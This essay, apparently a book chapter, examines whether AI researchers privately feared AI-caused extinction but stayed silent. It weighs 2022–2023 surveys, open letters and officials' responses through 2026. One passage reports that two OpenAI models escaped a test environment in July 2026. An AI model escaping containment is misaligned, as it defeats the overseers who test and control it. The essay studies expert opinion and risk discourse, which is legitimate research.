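A poll misses people too, but unlike a list of signatures, it usually comes with a count of them. Ackerman and colleagues reported that 970 of the specialists they invited did not complete the survey. Depending on what those 970 thought, the share of all 1,138 invited who considered a natural origin more likely could be anywhere from 12 to 97 percent. It is probably near the 81 percent found among those who replied, unless one side was much keener to answer, a risk readers can judge for themselves.

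A poll doesn't identify allies, however. A statement in which signers disclose their disagreements would provide names and some idea of how opinion is divided. The *Science* letter came close, since its signers held different opinions but made the same request. Readers, though, learned which way a signer leaned only if a reporter asked. Each signer could have put a probability beside their name.

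If the Center for AI Safety had asked each signer of its 2023 statement to estimate the probability of extinction, Bruce Schneier would have noticed the word "extinction" before he signed, and readers would have seen whether signers put the chance at 1 percent or 50 percent. But fewer people would have signed, because a number is easier to ridicule than a general concern, and a chief executive's lawyers might have objected to giving one.

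The organisers could also have left the sentence unchanged and printed a short reply from well-known sceptics next to it. Worried researchers would still have found Hinton's name there, and doubtful ones would have found Ng's. Newspapers would have had a disagreement to report instead of a warning, which would have suited the aim of opening up discussion but made it harder to persuade governments to act.

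## Was there a silence among AI researchers before May 2023?

When the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Dan Hendrycks said that many AI researchers privately worried about catastrophe, and that even people in the field wrongly believed only a handful did. The best evidence on both claims comes from the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when two groups separately surveyed AI researchers about catastrophic risks. One of the groups also asked researchers to guess how their colleagues would answer.

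### What language researchers expected of one another

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. In May and June 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of disputed statements. They then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20 to 40 percent. The idea came from two surveys of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects only "what most people think most people think".

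Researchers counted as active if they had published at least two papers in the main NLP outlets over the previous three years. Of the 6,323 active researchers, 327 answered, about 5 percent. They were not representative of the field. Among them, 58 percent lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association, and 73 percent worked in universities. About three quarters followed NLP on Twitter.

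Four statements concerned major risks and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. In the version of their paper published in 2023, Michael and colleagues compared the average guess with the share who agreed, leaving out people who took no side. The last two rows of the table cover other subjects.

| Statement | Average guess | Agreed |
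|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
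| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |

Respondents did not underestimate their colleagues' concern. They expected 37 percent to find an AI catastrophe plausible, and 36 percent did. They were almost as accurate about how many wanted the field to take AGI seriously. The only statement about AI's future for which they clearly underestimated support was the one about automation transforming society, which is as much a hope as a fear. By comparison, the husbands in Riyadh underestimated support for women working by 24 points.

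The last two rows show that this method can detect large mistakes about what colleagues believe. Respondents thought nearly half the field believed scaling up existing methods would solve almost everything, but only 17 percent did. Two thirds considered most of the field's research dubious, but respondents expected fewer than half to say so. Michael and colleagues suggested that critics of the field's standards might be less likely to voice their views in public. If so, NLP researchers did have an unspoken opinion, but it was about the quality of their field's research.

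### How far to trust the guesses

An average guess can be accurate even when most individual guesses are wrong. Suppose that the 36 percent who found a catastrophe plausible thought 60 percent of their colleagues agreed with them, while everyone else guessed 24 percent. The average guess would still be 37 percent. Something similar happened when respondents guessed how many of their colleagues thought governments should regulate NLP. The average guess was within six points of the true figure of 41 percent, but 31 percent of respondents guessed below 20. If people made this kind of mistake about catastrophe, the worried ones overestimated their support, which would hardly have kept them quiet. The others would have underestimated how common the worry was, and may have felt freer to laugh at it.

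Michael and colleagues also warned that people who have no idea tend to guess near the middle. If a quarter of respondents guessed 50 percent on the catastrophe question for that reason, the rest guessed about 33 percent on average, a real but very small underestimate of three points.

The sample is a more serious problem. Respondents guessed what all active researchers thought, but Michael and colleagues could check those guesses only against the answers of 327 volunteers. If worried researchers were less willing to take part, the true share was higher than 36 percent and the field did underestimate it. Heavy Twitter users may also know more about their colleagues' opinions than researchers who rarely use it. Only 22 percent of respondents had jobs in industry, where many of the first signers of the May 2023 statement worked.

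The 36 percent may include people who thought a catastrophe was possible but did not expect one, since "plausible" can mean likely or merely possible. Some respondents said nobody would hand an AI the "big red button", while others thought a small error by an AI could be disastrous in a tense enough international crisis. Several said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than all-out nuclear war. 23 percent of respondents found a catastrophe plausible but still expected NLP research to do more good than harm.

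Michael and colleagues concluded that AGI was a known controversy, and that thanks to their survey "we can know that we know that it's controversial". They were trying to create common knowledge that the field was split, without asking anyone to sign anything. About nine months later, the Center for AI Safety also tried to create common knowledge, through a signed statement.

### Half of which researchers?

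Between June and August 2022 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 replied, a response rate of 17 percent. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median for the worst outcome was 5 percent. About 48 percent of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 25 percent gave it no chance.

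Public speakers turned this into the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. Sundin objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the figure came from a different question, about humans failing to control AI, which only 162 people had answered. Those 162 were 4 percent of everyone invited.

Sundin's 4 percent is misleading because AI Impacts put that question to only a random subset of respondents, so the others had not refused to answer it. A random sample of 162 people has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is good enough for a rough figure. But Sundin was right that 162 people are not the "over 700 top academics" whom the historian Yuval Noah Harari had cited in the New York Times.

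The answers to the two extinction questions were also inconsistent. The median probability was 10 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, but 5 percent when the question covered any cause involving AI, even though the broader event must be at least as likely. AI Impacts thought the difference might be noise between two random groups, or that respondents might have found the more specific story more convincing.

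Other critics blamed the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered the next round of the survey, which used nearly the same questions. In the article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He disliked having to assume that machines would outperform people at everything, and he declined to take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

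Dietterich's objection applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the two questions about extinction, which asked people to assume nothing and produced medians just as high. His refusal is a better reason to doubt the survey, because if sceptics tend to decline, those who answer will look more worried than the field. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended it in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, where she wrote that the invitations did not mention risk. In 2022 she had also shown people the names and logos of different organisations, including one known for its fear of AI, and found no systematic effect on how many replied.

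Hendrycks's first claim holds even if nobody who ignored the survey was worried. About 270 of the 559 people who answered the question with five outcomes gave at least a 10 percent chance to the worst one. That is roughly 6 percent of everyone invited, which is more than a handful. But only 50 people put the chance at 50 percent or higher, so whether there were many "doomers" depends on what the word means. Another source points to a similar general level of worry. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) mentions a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert saw a 3.9 percent chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. AI Impacts had doubts about that sample because the organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert although he was not one.

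### Worried on paper, calm in public

Some people in the AI safety movement argued that researchers' public tone did not match these answers. They thought that if half of a profession saw a one in ten chance that its work would end in catastrophe, its conferences and social media should have sounded far more alarmed. This is an argument that researchers hid their worry, but the survey also contains good reasons why a worried researcher might say little without being afraid to speak.

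AI Impacts showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine might pursue its goal at the expense of anything its designers had left out, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Some 58 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 27 percent thought that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI at that time, and 40 percent thought it less valuable. Someone who thinks the problem is important but less valuable to work on now will sincerely choose to work on something else. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2059, so many respondents probably thought there was time.

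Other researchers had hopes as well as fears. On average, survey respondents gave a 24 percent chance to an extremely good outcome and a 14 percent chance to an extremely bad one. A researcher with those expectations could give an optimistic talk about AI without misrepresenting her views, especially if nobody asked her about the risk of an extremely bad outcome.

Many respondents had also barely considered the question. In the next round, Grace found that people who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of machines smarter than humans gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. She offered this as proof that committed activists were not driving the result, and it is good evidence for that. It also counts against the idea of a silenced field, because people who first think of a number while filling in a form have not been hiding it.

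None of this rules out preference falsification. Neither group reported asking respondents whether they had ever voiced their worry in public or what they thought would happen if they did, so the surveys measure respondents' private views but not the views they expressed in public. There is a hint that the two may differ in the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people who worked on the long-term risks of AI. A commenter puzzled by differences from an earlier set of estimates suggested that people may be readier to publish low estimates under their own names than high ones. But this was one of three guesses, and it concerned people whose work already involved discussing extinction.

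### People who said they had held back

David Krueger, who started the May 2023 statement, remembered mockery and a taboo. His account is first-hand, but it covers most of his career, and a taboo that was strong in the mid-2010s could have weakened by 2022. Hendrycks was describing other people's private conversations, which nobody else can check. The survey of NLP researchers is evidence against his second claim, that the AI community itself misjudged the number of worried people, unless those researchers were much better informed than the rest of the field.

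Geoffrey Hinton is the most famous example of someone who waited to speak. CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* reported his confirmation at the start of May 2023 that he had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and had not left to criticise Google. The Daily Beast's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Quits Google With a Dire Warning* also reported that he had not wanted to speak out until he had left.

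Hinton did hold back, but he described the pressure of having an employer, which a longer list of worried colleagues would not have eased. He was unlikely to lose his standing among computer scientists. He had also come to his concerns late in his career, and if they were recent, he had not hidden them for long. Some who stayed at Google, including Demis Hassabis, who ran its AI laboratory, were able to sign a sentence as mild as the Center's.

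Struckman and Kupiec interviewed 21 signers of the March 2023 letter and did not list safety in numbers among their motives. They had written to the first hundred signers whose email addresses were public, and to nearly all the early signers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If signers had felt relief at finally being able to speak, the interviews might have shown it.

Ricardo Baeza-Yates said the main signatories mattered to him because their names gave the letter a chance of making an impact. He valued them more for the attention they would bring than for protection. Moshe Vardi valued the letter as the "first public statement from many tech leaders" that AI was too important to leave to the free market. His remark suggests that something new was happening in March 2023, but it concerns company leaders and economic policy. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado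 State University, had been concerned for years about the state of AI research because, he said, poorly reviewed publications and the popular press had misled people about what AI could do.

The signers mostly feared harms other than extinction, such as false information, fraud, job losses and people growing too attached to chatbots. "Doomsday is not upon us", Vardi said. Newspapers had been writing about these worries for years, so there was no taboo against voicing them.

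The interviews could not reach anyone who had been too frightened to sign, but they did turn up some hidden doubt. One signer, whom Struckman and Kupiec quote anonymously, admitted to not having read the whole letter and not believing all of it. This person publicly supported a text whose flaws they would discuss only in private. The pressure to sign may have been slight, but this gap between public and private views is at least as clear as any the interviewers found among people who were worried.

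### What had already changed by the end of May

Researchers' opinions had begun to shift before ChatGPT. Between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome rose from 9 to 14 percent, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 to 69 percent. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Grace plotted every answer and noticed a new group of very pessimistic ones. The median stayed at 5 percent, so most of the increase came from people who were already more worried than average or had newly become very worried. The answers were confidential, so the change is hard to explain by people feeling safer to voice concern once others had.

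ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Millions of people could now try systems that had been familiar mainly to specialists, and Roose linked the growing urgency of AI leaders' warnings to both the public's enthusiasm and the technology's rapid improvement. A researcher who first mentioned extinction in the spring of 2023 may have been reacting to GPT-4, independently of what other researchers were saying. Both big surveys took place too early to show how many researchers had changed their minds.

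People were already discussing the subject publicly by then. In early May, The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, by an Associated Press reporter, called sounding alarms about AI "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" and named Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among those doing it. The March letter had been in the news for more than a month. AI Impacts listed ten places that had cited its 2022 survey, five of them in the New York Times, on a page it last updated four days before the Center published its statement. A worried researcher could therefore have learned from an ordinary newspaper that many others in her field saw some risk of extinction.

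The company heads had also spoken. According to Roose, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023 to discuss regulation. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that the risks of advanced AI were serious enough for the government to intervene. A week before the statement, he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international safety organisation modelled on the one that monitors nuclear energy.

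Fear of colleagues is therefore a poor explanation for most of the quiet among researchers in 2022. Indifference and honest uncertainty fit the survey answers better, since many people gave the danger a modest probability and thought other work mattered more. Fear could still explain why a smaller group kept quiet, such as doctoral students with sceptical supervisors or engineers at companies racing to release their next model. Krueger's account makes it likely that such people existed, but the surveys could not single them out and nobody had counted them.

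The mistake Hendrycks described may have been more common outside the profession. One of the organisers of the NLP survey posted its results in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, on a forum popular with people who worry about AI. A reader was pleasantly surprised, having expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or to think it might be catastrophic. Grace wrote that people had often assumed, or said outright, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and thought this would have been a strong reason for the public to feel reassured. Ministers and journalists who believed this had more to learn from a list of famous names than the researchers on the list did.

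## What AI experts said afterwards

If the May 2023 statement set off a reputational cascade among AI researchers, their public talk of extinction should have grown much more than their private worry about it.

### Private estimates after the statement

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the autumn of 2023. According to Scientific American, it invited about 20,000 researchers, nearly five times as many as in 2022, and 2,778 answered. It asked some respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 answers. The median for this question was also 5 percent in 2022.

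AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a majority of respondents put the chance at 5 percent or more every time, as a majority had in 2022. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent put it at 10 percent or more. In 2022, 48 percent had done so on the question with five outcomes. Katja Grace argues that similar answers to different wordings make the finding robust, though they can't correct for who chose to reply.

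Private worry therefore seems to have stayed about level between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the same period, hundreds of researchers signed the one-sentence statement about extinction. This is better explained by researchers disclosing worries they already had than by their being persuaded to worry.

The evidence is weak, though. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 percent while many people change their minds, for example if the share answering 5 percent or more rises from 51 to 60 percent. The 2023 survey also covered a broader group of researchers. Most importantly, there is still no measure of public speech to compare with the private estimates.

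The series breaks off after 2023. In July 2025, Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). Sixteen months later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. Its new estimates came from 241 language models.

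More recent surveys have used different questions or sampled different groups. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, far short of extinction. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023 and gave an average of 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

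*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers another reason why some researchers say nothing. Many of the AI experts surveyed knew little about the main ideas of AI safety, and a list of names does not teach anyone those ideas. Those who knew least were also the least concerned, but it is unclear whether knowledge causes concern, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. The finding also fits poorly with the 2023 survey, in which the median estimate among people who had barely considered the subject was the same as everyone else's.

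### Looking for people the list set free

The clearest evidence that the statement worked as its organisers intended would be a researcher saying they felt able to talk about the subject once Hinton had signed. Such accounts are hard to find. The list gives each signer's job title but not what they had said before, so finding out who was speaking for the first time would require searching the talks and posts of several hundred people.

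Three years later, many people at AI companies began to speak bluntly about extinction, within about a day of one another. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted a thread on X. He accused Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected some of the responses.

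| Speaker | Time after Coxon's post about the end of the decade | Responding to | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | 1 hour 23 minutes | Coxon | More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 4 hours 38 minutes | Hubinger | Unsure about literal extinction, but finds the pace terrifying |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | 16 hours 11 minutes | Coxon | The worry is common among her peers |
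| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | 21 hours 20 minutes | Another user | He and his colleagues are scared, and this is not marketing |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

As in a reputational cascade, the later speakers mentioned earlier ones, and Wolfe responded to Hubinger rather than Coxon. But they were reacting to a colleague's resignation that week, and none of the four posts in the table mentions the list of May 2023.

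Zeteo's writers thought the respondents sounded as if they had known the danger for a long time and "had been holding it in", but some of them probably had not been. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Hubinger led a team with a similar purpose. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes Paul Christiano, another of Coxon's supporters, as a longstanding believer in the risk. Their colleagues are unlikely to have been surprised. The bluntness was new to the public, and so was the sight of staff from rival companies agreeing in front of millions of people.

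Coxon did allege something closer to preference falsification. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear when he talked to them. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If they are right, the heads of the companies were still softening their public views three years after several of them signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, and signing it may have made them look more candid than they were. The evidence that they were softening their views is two insiders' reports of what their colleagues believed.

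According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". His reply made it safer for Anthropic's staff to agree too, although Hubinger had already spoken.

### A mild letter in July, plain words in September

In September, Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Wolfe and Thomas spoke about extinction. Six weeks earlier, they had all signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which does not mention it.

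This is the order one would expect if a mild public signature makes a stronger statement easier. Marks linked to the letter in his post and explained that many staff "desperately want to slow down". But recent events had also alarmed the signers. In July two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, and one signer mentioned an attack on Hugging Face. Matthew Rahtz, who tests AI systems at Google, commented beside his signature that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years in that job. Christiano said that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). People who respond to the same alarming events will speak at about the same time, even if they don't influence one another. Unlike the survey answers of 2023, these remarks suggest that private worry was rising along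 with public statements.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's reach with that of earlier warnings. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days, although he was less senior than Leike and said much the same thing.

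Lichtenberg credits the timing, because Americans had turned against data centres in early 2026 and were receptive to criticism of the industry. He also applies Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, and rightly notes that such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. His list of earlier warnings includes Hinton's departure from Google and the July letter, but not the May 2023 statement.

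The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman takes nearly the opposite view of the statement's importance in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He rejects the warning, but writes that it became a "rallying cry" for people working in AI. Neither writer offers a way to measure its influence. Journalists' memories are a fair guide to what the public noticed, but a worried doctoral student might have remembered Hinton's signature long after newspapers stopped covering the statement.

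The organisers' reasoning was familiar by then. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the comments that 70 of the letter's signers left beside their names. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in every laboratory, in China as well as the United States, saw that all the others wanted to slow down.

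Employees of Google and OpenAI had used similar reasoning in another 2026 letter, about pressure from the American government to drop limits on military AI. They wrote that officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their aim as "shared understanding and solidarity". These signers wanted to act together, whereas the Center for AI Safety had wanted to make a concern less embarrassing to admit. They were less worried about being laughed at than about being the only ones to slow down.

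### What a list of names cannot remove

In June 2024, a year after the Center's statement, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about their right to warn the public. "Broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", they wrote, except to the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names.

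The letter's signers were responding to a report the month before by the news site Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition. The signers asked companies to give up such agreements, set up an anonymous way to report risks, allow open criticism and promise not to retaliate. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, according to Engadget.

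A contract changes the calculation for the researcher whose threshold was seven. Ridicule costs her 10 minus the number of colleagues already speaking, and honesty is worth 3 to her. Suppose speaking would also forfeit shares worth 4. With *n* colleagues speaking, it is now worth

V = 3 − (10 − n) − 4 = n − 11

If all ten of her colleagues speak, nobody will laugh at her, but she still loses 1 by joining them, so a longer list cannot help her. She would need the company to release her from the contract, or she would have to give up the money.

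Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving it up made him harder to accuse of promoting the company's shares. Hinton, Leike, Sharma, Turner and Coxon all spoke out when they left their employers or afterwards. This suggests that employers held people back more than colleagues' scorn did. It isn't proof, because a resignation also attracts reporters who would have ignored the same opinion from a current employee.

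Dismissal is the other penalty that a list cannot remove. In October 2026 three safety researchers fired by OpenAI disputed their dismissals in an open letter. They said the firings might have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, staff who believed the researchers' account would expect a higher penalty for speaking.

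A few days earlier, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the company's "culture is broken" (Milmo 2026, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*). He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, while still an employee, but aired his complaint about OpenAI only when he resigned.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at technology companies that predates the AI statements. Idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out, then the company breaks up their team and announces that their work is now everyone's responsibility. Its examples include Frances Haugen at Meta and Timnit Gebru at Google. A company can break up a team without punishing any one person, so protection against retaliation would not prevent it.

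In June 2024, 46 percent of the signers withheld their names, compared with 24 percent on the first day of *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The drop may not mean that speaking became safer, because the 2024 signers were criticising their employers, while OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, as Mowshowitz noted. Sam Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That roughly a quarter of the signers still withheld their names from a letter their employers supported suggests that many employees doubted the support would last, though some may only have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

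Mockery by other researchers, the penalty Krueger remembered, has probably declined more clearly. Almost no Meta employees were on the Center's list, but 62, including the company's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. Hiring may explain part of this, and the two texts made different claims. Still, a junior researcher who raises the danger now can point to chief scientists at several companies who share some version of the worry. No one has published a measure of how often colleagues mocked such worries before and after 2023, so it is unclear whether the mockery faded because people spoke out or had already begun to fade.

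### The people who disagreed

The list also gave sceptics something to answer. Andrew Ng's letter came a week after the statement, and three years later Klainerman opened his essay by quoting the statement in full. Yann LeCun was already a confident critic of such warnings and needed little prompting.

Klainerman doubts that AI will soon improve itself without human direction. He accepts that programs can improve parts of themselves, as AlphaEvolve did with algorithms used to train its own language model. But he compares doing so without human direction to making life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of a cell's components yet can't assemble a self-sustaining cell. He also grants that many of AI's recent mathematical proofs are correct, but thinks science advances through new concepts, for which nobody can write down a target in advance.

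The comparison shows that having the parts doesn't guarantee a working whole, but it is weaker evidence of how close AI researchers are to one. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, commented on the July letter that the models were taking over more of his team's work every month, including designing experiments. He was unsure where this would end.

Klainerman expects the warnings to produce a movement that is "intensely vocal and moralizing". This is the closest thing to testimony that lists of worried experts put pressure on doubters, but it is a prediction, and he published his own doubts under his name. He is also a mathematician, so he risks little by disagreeing with the heads of AI companies, while an engineer at one of those companies might be more careful.

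In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what divides the two camps by using language models to extract conclusions and their premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When the researchers paired pessimistic conclusions with optimistic ones from other speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs about existential risk and 37 percent of pairs about AI's effect on jobs.

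They took LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as an example. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and to spread quickly, so that nobody gains a lasting advantage and people's own AI assistants can block hostile ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. The two men disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and counting signatures cannot settle either question.

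Across all the topics discussed in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. If so, the worried were still the ones who had to justify themselves, at least on a podcast about technology, as the doubters did at Love Canal. This is weak evidence, however, because the difference is less than half a premise and the guests were people willing to be interviewed for hours. An anonymous survey asking both worried and doubtful researchers whether they say what they think at work would be a much better test of which side feels more pressure.

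## What officials said afterwards

At a White House press briefing at the end of March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected "literally everyone on Earth" to die without an indefinite pause in AI development. According to the White House transcript, she laughed and teased him about his delivery. When he asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?", she replied that the administration had a comprehensive process in place. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported that several other people in the room chuckled too.

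Two months later, on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a reporter asked whether President Biden agreed that AI posed a risk of extinction. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records no laughter. Jean-Pierre didn't say whether Biden agreed. She said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, and that companies had to make their products safe before releasing them. She attributed the statement to "Elon Musk and CEOs", although Musk had signed only the March letter. At the next day's White House briefing, a reporter asked John Kirby, who spoke for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. He spoke of "promise" and "peril" and ended, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously."

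If a reputational cascade had reached officials, mockery should have faded as more people spoke. It may have faded in these briefings, but they are only a few exchanges, and Doocy's dramatic delivery probably caused some of the laughter. The statement more clearly affected the two May answers, because reporters were asking about it, though neither official used the word "extinction". A spokesperson's job is to give somebody else's position, so the answers are not evidence of what either official privately thought.

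### A prime minister who had already heard

Britain had published a plan for AI at the end of March that left existing regulators to apply general principles in their own industries. Hayward (2023) called the government "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the Center's sentence came out. The fifth paragraph of their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they had discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". All three executives also signed the Center's sentence.

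Sunak then shared that sentence on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them. He did not say whether he shared the concern. When asked directly at London Tech Week in June, where he appeared beside Demis Hassabis, Sunak mentioned jobs and misuse, then described "very significant risks that some would call existential", as quoted in The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

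### Speaking in quotation marks

In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence aloud to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She introduced it as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". In her own words, she spoke only of "very real threats".

Sunak went further at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, saying that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He then quoted the sentence in full. He immediately added that people need not lose sleep over the risk, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

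Sunak and von der Leyen used the word "extinction" only while quoting other people. A researcher who says that AI could kill everyone makes a claim about AI that colleagues can mock her for getting wrong. The two leaders could report that hundreds of experts had said it, which was true whether or not the experts were right. A politician afraid of ridicule can therefore mention an alarming idea without being responsible for it. The Center's sentence suited this because it was short enough to read out whole. Neither leader quoted the March letter.

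By October Sunak had met the company heads, and his government was publishing its own analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services, so he did not need the list for information. But he had to answer to voters and his party. In the same speech he called an optimistic talk about AI "the easy speech" and said it would be tempting to decide that "the risks of political failure are too great". The names on the list helped explain to the public why a prime minister was talking about something many people knew from films.

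A public warning also makes silence riskier for officials, because a minister who ignored hundreds of experts saying that AI could cause extinction would have no excuse if something went wrong. Saying that the government is looking at the matter carefully commits it to almost nothing, so even a minister who privately considers the idea absurd might give that answer. That would be preference falsification in the opposite direction from the one the Center had in mind. The polite answers of May 2023 are therefore weak evidence that officials were worried.

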